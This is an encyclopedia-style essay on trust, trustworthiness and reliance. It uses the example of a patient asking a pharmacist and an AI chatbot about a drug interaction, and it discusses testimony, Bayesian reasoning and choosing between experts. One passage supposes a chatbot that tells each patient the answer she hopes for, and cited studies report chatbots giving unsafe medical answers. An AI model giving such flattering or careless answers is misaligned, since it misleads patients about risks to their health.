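# Trustworthiness in informants and AI systems, and how trust can track it

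## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance are

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on, such as a doctor, a newspaper or the neighbour with the spare key. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they depend on. Ideally the two go together, but people often trust the untrustworthy or distrust the trustworthy. Philosophers have mostly written about trust between people. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines, first in autopilots and factory controllers and now in chatbots, which people ask questions they once asked only each other.

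Suppose a patient with a prescription for blood pressure medicine has just bought a cold remedy and wants to know whether she can take the two together. She asks a pharmacist, and later at home she asks an AI system the same question. Both answers are yes.

Questions like hers are common. In a West Health–Gallup poll of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, one in four reported using AI for health information. Among recent users, 46% wanted to understand the side effects of a medicine, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a Texas woman who consults ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections.

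### From the source to the outcome

Everyday talk of "trust" mixes up five things in this case. The pharmacist and the AI system each have an actual trustworthiness, which includes how good they are at spotting dangerous combinations. The patient's impression of this is their perceived trustworthiness. She may then trust one or both of them, which means she is prepared to depend on an answer that could be wrong. She relies on an answer when she acts on it in deciding what to do with the tablets. The outcome, such as a quiet night or a dizzy spell, affects what she thinks of the source next time.

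In a standard model in psychology, impressions lead to attitudes, and attitudes lead to behaviour. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* to distinguish the terms, but they also collect evidence that one step often doesn't lead to the next.

How reliable a source is can differ widely from how reliable people think it is. *DrugRAG* (2025) gave ten language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot, 141 questions in the style of a pharmacy licensing exam, and their scores ranged from 46% to 92%. Patients don't see these scores, and even a weak model can write a fluent answer. Patients' own questions are also messier than exam questions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 such questions and found between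 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. Yet in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), nearly all the people who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. Together, these results suggest that users can't easily tell which answers are bad, though the comparison is rough because the physicians assessed models from mid-2025 and an answer can be helpful without being safe.

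A good impression may not lead to trust, either. Everett and colleagues note that ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match ratings of trust in it, partly because some people are slower to trust in general. University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports experiments with artificial moral advisers in which participants who agreed with the adviser's decision still expected to disagree with AI in future. Similarly, the patient could think this one answer is correct and still be wary of the chatbot.

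Trust in an AI system and reliance on it do not always go together. Some people report trusting a system but never use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its participants, faced with everyday moral dilemmas, rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. Figures on use are therefore weak evidence of trust. HealthDay reports that 27% of the recent users in the Gallup poll turned to a chatbot because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Someone could have either reason and still think poorly of the chatbot.

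The outcome can also mislead, because a risky combination of medicines may do no harm on the first night. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The sailing had seemed normal, so they had no reason to revise their trust. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust is unlikely to grow. When people do get information about accuracy, they respond to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems that they had been told were accurate or had seen to be accurate. However, those experiments used narrow formats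 such as yes-or-no cues, so they provide little evidence about how people adjust over many free-flowing conversations.

### Why trust is more than reliance

The philosopher Richard Holton holds that to rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen. People rely on chairs, the weather and alarm clocks. If an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed, as she might if a friend had promised to wake her and didn't bother. Annette Baier made this contrast between disappointment and betrayal central to the subject. According to the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor. They disagree about what that factor is, and candidates include an expectation of goodwill, a belief that the other person has a commitment, and a readiness to hold that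 person responsible.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Katherine Hawley's example of the difference between trust and reliance. A colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and you get used to eating the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day there are no leftovers. If instead the two of you like eating together, the colleague describes tomorrow's menu and you say how much you look forward to it, an apology seems due if no lunch appears. You miss lunch in both cases, but in the second the colleague has, in some measure, taken on an obligation to you.

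Some philosophers distinguish trust from reliance less sharply. On what Karen Jones calls "risk-assessment views", to trust people is just to rely on them because the risk looks low. Paul Faulkner allows two kinds of trust. His "predictive" trust is reliance together with a belief that the other party will come through, and it can only be disappointed. "Affective" trust adds the expectation that others ought to come through because one depends on them, and only this kind can be betrayed. "Therapeutic trust" is a difficult case for views that make betrayal essential to trust. For example, parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. This looks like trust, although the parents would probably be disappointed rather than betrayed if it went wrong.

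The distinction between trust and reliance seems to separate the pharmacist from the AI system. If the pharmacist guessed because the queue was long, the patient can resent it. If a chatbot gives her a wrong answer, she may be angry with the company that built it, but resentment towards the program itself is harder to make sense of. Some critics therefore dismiss the idea of trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". Jones is less dismissive. She holds that people can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". Everett and colleagues set the conceptual dispute aside and ask whether people in fact treat AI as something they can trust. Apparently people do, since participants in a study reported in a preprint they cite found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence about people's attitude, but the philosophers can still say that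 people have it towards the wrong kind of thing.

### Accepted vulnerability, in a particular domain

Trusting someone also means accepting some vulnerability to them. Trust can involve this vulnerability and still be a form of reliance because, on Holton's account, relying on something means planning on it, which does not require being sure of it. If we relied only on what we believed would happen, we would not see ourselves as at risk. The patient can trust the pharmacist and take both tablets on his word while knowing that pharmacists make mistakes.

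The patient cannot remove the risk entirely and still trust the pharmacist. If she checks every part of the pharmacist's answer against the leaflet and two websites before she opens the box, she is relying mainly on her own research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way, by which point the trust seems to have gone. Nobody has managed to specify how much checking is too much. Preparing for failure, unlike surveillance, seems to be compatible with trust. Parents who buy extra insurance before lending the car have not stopped trusting the driver. The patient could similarly keep an emergency number by the bed.

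Trust is also usually limited in scope. Philosophers write it as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X, or A trusts B in domain D. You might trust your neighbour to water the plants but not to look after your daughter, or trust your pharmacist about drug interactions but not about investments. Most philosophers treat this form as basic and explain the simpler "A trusts B" in terms of it. Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, and nobody explains Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular purpose. Both objections have some force for close personal relationships but matter much less for informants, whose competence nearly always has limits.

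With AI systems, the domain can be hard to identify. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents were more willing to trust AI for healthcare than generative AI, which produces text and images. When the patient asks her chatbot about her tablets, she is using both. People can make such distinctions when they can see the parts of a system. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. A chatbot has a single text box for drug interactions, tax law and poetry, so the patient has no visible parts to help her distinguish between domains.

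### Three senses of "warranted"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is plausible if the conditions for having it exist. It is well-grounded if the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. It is justified if it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it.

Trust is not plausible between people who feel nothing but antagonism towards each other. A patient whose pharmacist has humiliated her in front of a full shop may be unable to trust him however good his record, and trying harder will not help. The dispute over whether anyone can really trust an AI system is also about plausibility. If trust requires a trustee with a will, people cannot trust an AI system that lacks one, no matter how accurate it is.

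Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Suppose the pharmacist displays his licence, works for a reputable chain and has given the patient sound advice for ten years. Last month he stopped checking for drug interactions and began saying yes to everyone, and nobody has noticed. The patient's trust is reasonable because her evidence is excellent, but it is misplaced because he is no longer trustworthy.

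In the reverse case, he is as careful as ever, but she is new in town and trusts him only because he looks like her favourite uncle. He is trustworthy, but she trusts him by luck, since she would have trusted a careless man with the same face. It would also be luck if she picked a chatbot for its cheerful name and it turned out to be excellent on drug interactions. A good outcome would not show that she chose well in either case.

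One dispute about what justifies trust is whether its benefits can count as reasons for it. A patient in an emergency room might be rational to trust the physicians because trust keeps her calm, whatever her evidence about them. Pamela Hieronymi replies that the usefulness of trusting people doesn't bear on whether they are trustworthy, and so gives no reason for trust in the full sense. Her reply is persuasive when the question is whether a combination of medicines is safe, since feeling calm does not make the combination safe.

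Internalists and externalists disagree about whether trust is justified only if the person who trusts has access to her reasons. Internalists say it is. Externalists require only that a reliable process produced the trust, and they can point out that people respond to signs too subtle and numerous to list. On their account, a regular customer is justified in trusting a pharmacist if she has picked up that the pharmacist is careful, even if she can't say how. Common sense suggests, however, that you ought to be able to say why you believed someone when a mistake could put you in hospital.

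### The definition used in research on automation

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators needed a concept of trust that they could measure and apply to machines. Lee and See found that existing definitions differed on what kind of thing trust is. Some defined it as an expectation. Others, including the widely used one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and a few defined it as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. If trust were defined as behaviour, she would be counted as not trusting it.

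They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. An agent here can be a person or a piece of automation that acts on someone's behalf. The definition includes the vulnerability that philosophers insist on, and it ties trust to what the person needs done. It leaves out the extra factor, since it doesn't require the agent to have goodwill or a commitment, or the person who trusts to feel betrayed by failure. Someone with an early flight who counts on her alarm clock arguably trusts it in this sense, though philosophers use that same case as an example of something that isn't trust. The closest philosophical term is Faulkner's "predictive trust".

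Lee and See wrote that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, whereas automation has no intentions of its own, although it reflects its designers' intentions and people may attribute intentions to it. A machine also doesn't know that anyone trusts it. This seems to have mattered in an experiment they describe, set in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or, in another condition, to what they believed was a human colleague, but the same controller ran the pump both times. How the operators thought others saw them affected whether they handed control to the supposed colleague, but not whether they handed it to the machine.

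The thinner notion has a clear advantage in the medicine case because a researcher can ask about the pharmacist and the chatbot in the same terms and compare the answers with how well each performs. Trust is calibrated when the answers match the performance. In practice, though, measures of trust can mix reliability with other qualities. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on a single scale. Two patients could get the same score, one because she thinks the chatbot is accurate and the other because she thinks it means well.

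## Competence and honesty: when an informant's word is good evidence

A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs an informant who is both competent and honest. A competent informant is likely to be right about the matter, and an honest one is disposed to say what he believes. Neither property is much use to her without the other. An honest pharmacist who knows nothing about drug interactions can only pass on his guesses, while a knowledgeable one who wants to make a sale may conceal a danger.

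Bernard Williams calls the two properties accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy, in his sense, is the care people take to form true beliefs, so an accurate person can still be wrong. A conscientious pharmacist with an out-of-date database, for example, will miss some dangerous drug combinations. Sincerity requires more than avoiding false statements. Banu notes in *Whom Do We Trust?* that Williams expected a sincere speaker to tell the truth completely, because listeners form beliefs from what he implies as well as what he states. If a pharmacist tells a patient that "plenty of people take those two together", she will conclude that the combination is safe. His statement may be true, but he has misled her if he knows that some of those people ended up in hospital.

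The philosopher Onora O'Neill adds reliability to competence and honesty. The pharmacist who stopped checking is no longer reliable, although he knows as much as before. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects the idea that more trust is a good aim in itself. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, and she would rather people placed trust intelligently, which includes refusing it. In her BBC essay *A Point of View*, she says this is hard partly because untrustworthy people have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they hide or distort the evidence. Drug interactions are harder to judge than everyday matters, where O'Neill thinks most of us still judge well because we know enough or can find it out.

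### Being recognisable as a good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagines a small, cooperative community whose members have different skills and depend on each other for information. He concludes that they need the concept to identify good informants, and he counts recognisability as part of being a good informant.

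Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what these people want from an informant on a given question. He should be honest and as likely to be right as their needs require. He should also be available, understandable and able to convince them, and they must be able to tell that he is a good informant on it. Craig did not mean the list as a strict definition, and the concept can still be useful when an item is missing.

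If the villagers want to know whether a tiger is coming, they can ask the man at the top of a tree, because they can see where he is and anyone up there is likely to see the tiger. Craig calls a feature like the man's position an "indicator property", meaning one that the inquirer can observe and that correlates closely with being right. The patient's nearest equivalent is the licence on the pharmacy wall, which is probably a less reliable sign of a correct answer about her tablets than height is of a good view.

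Jonathan Dancy objected that being recognisable isn't part of the concept of someone who knows, just as it isn't part of being a doctor, even though we want a healer we can recognise. Craig's account leaves some room for this, because once people start recommending informants to each other, an informant needs only some property that somebody can detect. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, defends Craig on the ground that a recommendation certifies an informant to a high standard. But people can recommend carelessly, and then a patient needs evidence about the person who made the recommendation. Dancy seems right that a pharmacist can know about drug interactions without anyone being able to tell, but a patient gains nothing from a good informant she can't pick out.

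Craig also separates informants from mere sources of information. An informant cooperates with the inquirer and understands why she wants to know. A pharmacist who sees why a patient is asking may warn her about alcohol even though she didn't mention it, whereas a thermometer gives only a reading. Whether an AI system could be an informant in this demanding sense depends partly on whether it can have motives, but people already question chatbots as they would informants.

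### How much a report should change a hearer's mind

Suppose one in ten of the combinations patients ask about is dangerous. A source warns against 90% of the dangerous combinations, but also against 20% of the safe ones. If it warns the patient about her tablets, how likely is her combination to be dangerous?

Out of 1,000 such questions, 100 concern dangerous combinations and 900 concern safe ones. The source gives 90 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so only a third of its warnings are correct. It catches 90% of the dangerous combinations, but safe ones are so common that its false warnings outnumber its correct ones.

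The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. To find the chance that a claim is true after a report, multiply the chance that it was true beforehand by the chance of getting the report if it is true. Then divide by the overall chance of getting the report. The chance that the claim is false has the same form and the same divisor. Dividing one by the other cancels the divisor and leaves a formula in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

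posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false)

The patient's prior odds of danger are 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 90% ÷ 20%, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 1/3.

If the source improved and warned against only 2% of safe combinations, the likelihood ratio would rise to 45, the odds of danger after a warning would be 5 to 1, and the probability would be 5/6, or about 83%. Catching more of the dangers would help far less. If the source caught every dangerous combination but still warned against 20% of the safe ones, a warning would raise the probability of danger to only about 36%.

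The pharmacist who says yes to everyone has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. He says yes whether the combination is safe or dangerous, so his answer, however pleasantly given, leaves the patient's odds unchanged. He is still right 90% of the time, because nine in ten combinations are safe. The original source gives many false warnings and is right only 81% of the time, but its answers are useful because the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 1.4% when it tells her the combination is safe. A chatbot that gave each patient the answer she seemed to hope for would be as uninformative as the pharmacist if her hopes were unrelated to the actual danger.

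Competence and honesty both affect the likelihood ratio. A pharmacist who decides by tossing a coin and sincerely reports the result has a ratio of 1. So does one who knows every interaction but always says the combination is safe in order to make a sale. Suppose instead that a pharmacist is as skilled as the original source but randomly withholds half his warnings because he wants to sell the cold remedy. He now warns against 45% of dangerous combinations and 10% of safe ones. The ratio is still 4.5, so his warning is as strong evidence as before. His reassurance is weaker evidence, since the chance of danger after he says "safe" is now about 6.4%. A patient who knows what tempts him can therefore give full weight to what he says against his own interest and discount the rest.

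### Independent and copied reports

Suppose the chatbot has the original rates of 90% and 20% and has warned the patient. She then asks a pharmacist with the same rates, who checks for himself and warns her too. If his errors are independent of the chatbot's, she can multiply her odds by 4.5 again, which raises them from 1:2 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. Over the 1,000 questions, the chatbot gives 270 warnings, of which 90 are correct and 180 are false. The pharmacist repeats 81 of the correct warnings and 36 of the false ones.

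If the pharmacist merely types her question into the same chatbot and reads out the reply, he will repeat all 270 warnings, including the false ones. The probability of danger stays at 1/3 because the patient has still heard from only one source, though she may feel that two have confirmed the danger.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) proves the general result that a second informant's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who repeats 80% of his leader's true opinions and 80% of the false ones adds no evidence by agreeing, even though he sometimes disagrees. An informant who copies only some of the time can still add some evidence. If the pharmacist copies the chatbot half the time and checks independently the other half, his warning raises the probability from about 33% to about 44%.

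An informant can be independent enough even if he starts from someone else's reasons. Goldman allows him to listen to those reasons, look for flaws the other person missed, and agree only after he has answered them. His agreement counts if he would probably have noticed that the claim was false. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's warning and then looks up the two drugs has added evidence. But if his reference book and the chatbot both rely on the same mistaken leaflet, they may share an error even though neither copied the other.

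### Whether hearers need evidence of reliability

These calculations require the rates, which patients rarely know. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that a source is reliable before she is justified in believing it. Gelfert writes in *Testimony* (2018) that most people on both sides agree that we can learn from what others tell us, but argue about how and when. In terms of the formula, one side requires evidence that the likelihood ratio is above 1, and the other lets the hearer presume it is until something suggests otherwise.

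David Hume claimed that our confidence in testimony comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*). On this view, we believe what people say because we have found that reports usually match the facts. This position is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference.

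C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has made enough observations to confirm that testimony is generally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example in which I ask Bill whether Alice speaks the truth, then have to ask Carly about Bill, so I am still relying on testimony. I could check some facts for myself, but not enough of history, medicine and biology. Goldman suggests a reply on Hume's behalf. Small children hear people talk about a cat or a toy under the piano while they can see both the object and the speaker looking at it. They may therefore collect good evidence, early in life, that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press the suggestion, and it gives less support to reports on specialist subjects, such as drug interactions, than to reports about everyday objects.

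Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism requires reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. She avoids generalising about all testimony because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. The patient might have such reasons after years of sound advice from the same pharmacist. Critics reply that the requirement is too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows next to nothing about him. Defenders answer that she can use the context. The stranger may look like a local, for example, and he has little to gain by sending her the wrong way. Young children are a harder case, since a three-year-old can't have built up a record of how reliable her parents are. Fricker sensibly exempts children who are still developing, but in doing so she concedes that some justified belief in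 testimony starts without evidence.

Thomas Reid thought that belief in testimony was justified by default. We rely on our eyes without first proving that they work, and he saw our reliance on other people as similar. In his view, humans naturally tend to tell the truth, believe what others tell them and sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Coady defends a related view, that a hearer can believe a speaker without having reasons to, as long as there are no reasons for doubt. One of his arguments, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* labels "Davidsonian" after Donald Davidson, starts from the fact that we understand each other. If people's statements had no general connection with the facts, an outsider could never work out what their words meant. This is a good argument that not all testimony is worthless, but people who share a language can still be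 unreliable about a particular subject, such as medicines.

The main objection to Reid and Coady is that their view licenses gullibility. If hearers may believe by default, they may apparently believe an anonymous blogger on a random website. Jennifer Lackey imagines finding a notebook dropped by aliens, containing a report, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it seems irrational. Some defenders reply that hearers must also watch for signs of error. This reply works better for the blogger than for the aliens, because a hearer has no idea what alien carelessness or deceit would look like.

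Watching for reasons to distrust a speaker also takes skill. Critics of Fricker cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at telling when testimony is false, though other researchers dispute this. If the evidence holds up, it counts against both Fricker's demand and Reid's assumption that people can sense when to withhold trust.

In practice, the two sides can often agree about particular cases. Goldman imagines that someone on the street states an advanced mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe it depends a great deal on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Similarly, if your eyes are closed, you may believe a man who describes the passing cars, until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. Both sides can accept these verdicts. The dispute matters most when the hearer knows nothing about the source, as is the case for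 many people when they first use a chatbot. Even then, a default right to believe wouldn't help the patient estimate the likelihood ratio, and she needs some idea of its size when a mistake could harm her.

### Whether trust can itself be a reason

Paul Faulkner argues that trusting a speaker can itself give the hearer a reason to believe him. This is one of several assurance views, which hold, as Nickel describes them, that people can acquire knowledge from others because telling someone something is a way of assuring them of it. When the pharmacist tells the patient that her tablets are safe, he gives her his word, and she can hold him to it. Nobody vouches for a thermometer reading in this way, though it may be just as accurate.

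Faulkner's account relies on what he calls affective trust. The patient depends on the pharmacist for the truth, and she expects him to recognise her dependence and tell her the truth because of it. If her dependence does move him and he knows his subject, his answer is likely to be true, so the expectation in her trust supports what he says. Philosophers who think that trust is a belief can explain this support more simply, since believing that someone is trustworthy is an ordinary reason to accept his word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who deny that trust is a belief, as Faulkner does, have to explain why trusting someone should give a reason to believe anything.

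The difficulty with Faulkner's explanation is that trust can be blind or, as he writes himself, show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence". A victim may trust a confidence trickster as much as the patient trusts her pharmacist, but the victim's trust doesn't make the trickster's story more likely to be true. A defender can reply that trust supplies only a provisional reason to believe, which evidence of deceit overrides. Trust can also change how speakers behave. A pharmacist who sees that the patient is counting on him may check the drug interaction twice, which makes his reports to her more reliable than his reports to a stranger.

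The reply works only when the speaker responds to trust, and the hearer needs some grounds to expect this. Faulkner's view therefore explains what the pharmacist owes the patient more convincingly than it explains how likely the tablets are to be safe.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose the patient asks two pharmacists and they disagree. A default right to believe what people say doesn't help her, because she can't believe both, and she asked because she couldn't settle the question from her own knowledge. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to assess the disputed issue themselves, since experts are much better trained. The alternative is to assess the experts.

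In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already wonders whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig thinks a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, because she lacks the experts' reasons for their views. Goldman replies that she may still have reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's, and he examines five possible sources of such reasons.

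She could listen to the experts' arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. If one pharmacist says that the cold remedy raises blood pressure and the other says that the dose is too low to matter, the patient can't tell who is right. She can notice, however, if one of them answers every objection and the other has no answers, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay highly for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

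The novice could count how many other experts agree with each side, but those experts may have copied each other. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. At the rates used earlier, three independent warnings multiply the odds of danger by about 91, whereas a warning from a leader and ninety-nine such followers multiplies them by only 4.5. For the same reason, Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous. When nearly all experts agree and the novice has reason to think they check each other's work, their agreement is good evidence. When opinion is more evenly divided, she would need to know how reliable and independent each group is, and she usually doesn't.

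Credentials and ratings are judgements by other experts about the two rivals. Goldman treats them as a further form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A licence is therefore good evidence of competence only if the profession's own methods and beliefs are sound. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which cast doubt on practitioners' expertise despite their many credentials. Credentials also help less in choosing between the rivals when both pharmacists have the same licence.

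Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman reports that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The gap is a reason to be cautious about company-sponsored research, though it doesn't prove distortion, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. If only one of two experts has something to gain, the novice has a reason to prefer the other. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what the novice should do if all of the experts may have biases, or if she doesn't know which ones do. Goldman sees a similar problem when a whole field has the same bias, for instance because its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding. Then the number of experts who agree and their credentials will mislead the novice too.

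Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a question that is esoteric at one time can be easy at another. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommended.

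But track records are often unavailable. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses, and a patient rarely learns how a pharmacist's advice to other customers turned out. Track records are also more informative for some questions than for others. Goldman notes that a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A guess is much more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the patient somehow learned the truth about ten combinations, with one in ten dangerous on average. The pharmacist who says yes to everyone would have a 35% chance of a perfect record. The source that catches 90% of dangers but gives false warnings in 20% of safe cases would have a 12% chance. To tell which was the better informant, the patient would have to compare their answers on the dangerous combinations separately, and ten questions would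 include only one on average.

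## Whether trustworthiness requires a motive, and whether an AI system can have it

Suppose two pharmacists catch the same share of dangerous drug combinations and raise the same share of false alarms. One checks for interactions because he knows his customers will act on what he tells them, and the other because his employer reads the log every evening. A patient who wants to know about her tablets today can ask either of them. Many philosophers would still call only the first one trustworthy, although they disagree about what he has that the second lacks. Their disagreement bears on AI systems because a chatbot may have no motives at all.

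### Any motive, or a shared interest

Diego Gambetta's account is the least demanding. He defines trust as a person's estimate of the probability that someone else will do something that affects her, made before she can monitor the action or when she never can. The other person is trustworthy if the probability that he will do something beneficial, or at least harmless, is high enough that she would consider cooperating with him. His motive can be fear, habit, vanity or kindness, so both pharmacists count as trustworthy.

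In the account's favour, people often trust others while knowing little about their minds. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to suppose that people have "traits sufficient to get the job done". The patient may have used the same pharmacy for years without wondering why the man behind the counter is careful.

If the second pharmacist's employer stopped reading the log, the patient would have a reason to wonder about his motive. He might then stop checking, and calling him trustworthy in Gambetta's sense would not have warned her of that. Karen Jones objects in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that a category open to every motive supports no useful generalisations, because all we learn about its members is that they are apt to do what they are trusted to do. Nor can there be a theory of how to make people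 more trustworthy if the category includes frightened people and kind people alike. Jones grants that Gambetta's notion of trust does better, because people's estimates of risk can help to explain what they do. Even for a patient who wants only a probability and not a theory, a pharmacist's motive may be the best guide to that probability when she has no record to go on.

If software can count as an agent, an AI system can easily be trustworthy in Gambetta's sense, because it needs only a high enough chance of giving good answers.

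On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person is motivated by his own interest in serving the truster's interests, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Only the interests that the truster counts on him to advance are relevant. For example, a pharmacist who hopes to keep a customer has reason to get her medicines right, but he would probably lose her if he interfered in her marriage. The account suits dealings between people who can predict little about each other except what serves their interests.

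The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but he can ignore it without endangering the relationship because they don't know about the daydreams. He seems to meet Hardin's conditions, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. Hardin could fairly answer that the employer is trustworthy about pay and hours but not about respect, though even the decent pay depends on a motive that the women would reject.

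Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov* raises a plainer problem. An army officer and the merchant Trifonov both profit from using army funds while the officer holds his post. When the posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he borrowed and denies they ever had an arrangement. Jones concludes that the officer's dependence had never moved Trifonov. He had pursued his own profit all along, and for a time this led him to act as if he cared that the officer was counting on him.

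A chatbot presumably has no interest in keeping a customer, but the company that sells it does. On Hardin's account, the company's interest includes the patient's only where it would lose something by neglecting her. She would notice slow or rude replies and might cancel her subscription, but she might never notice that a reassuring answer about her tablets was wrong. The company's self-interest therefore gives her more reason to expect pleasant service than accurate answers, unless courts, regulators or journalists make errors damaging to the company.

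### Goodwill and commitment

Annette Baier uses goodwill to explain her contrast between disappointment and betrayal. To trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us. Relying only on their fixed habits, their fear, or motives unrelated to us isn't trust. A friend who doesn't bother to make the wake-up call she promised can betray us because we were counting on her to care.

Richard Holton showed that relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust. A confidence trickster may rely on his victim's goodwill when he asks her for money. He is right that she is kind and will probably pay, but he doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley repairs the goodwill account of trust by adding that people who trust believe the other person owes them goodwill. The trickster doesn't believe this about his victim. Unwelcome trust raises a similar problem for the account. If an acquaintance counts on you as if you were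 a close friend, you may well object. You would hardly object to his optimism about your goodwill, so his trust must also place some demand on you.

Goodwill may not be necessary either. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. Jones describes a bad morning on which she snarls at everyone but still comes through for some of the people counting on her. If goodwill means friendly feeling, she lacks it that morning. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes what she calls a "meaningless catch all" for any positive motive. Jones defended a goodwill account in the 1990s but gave it up after rejecting both readings.

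On Baier's account, an AI system could be trustworthy only if it had a will that could be good or ill. A chatbot's kind sentences are weak evidence of goodwill, because a program can learn to produce them from kind people's writing. Nancy Potter's view is similarly demanding, since it treats trustworthiness as a virtue of character.

Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness requires no particular motive. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and will do it. To be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments, whatever one's motive, which takes caution in making new ones as well as diligence in keeping old ones. Commitments can be explicit or come with a role, and some are unwelcome. A colleague who merely brings too much lunch has not committed to sharing it, so nobody can complain when there are no leftovers. Hawley can also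 explain why we distrust a careless person who bears us no ill will, since we think he won't do what he is committed to doing.

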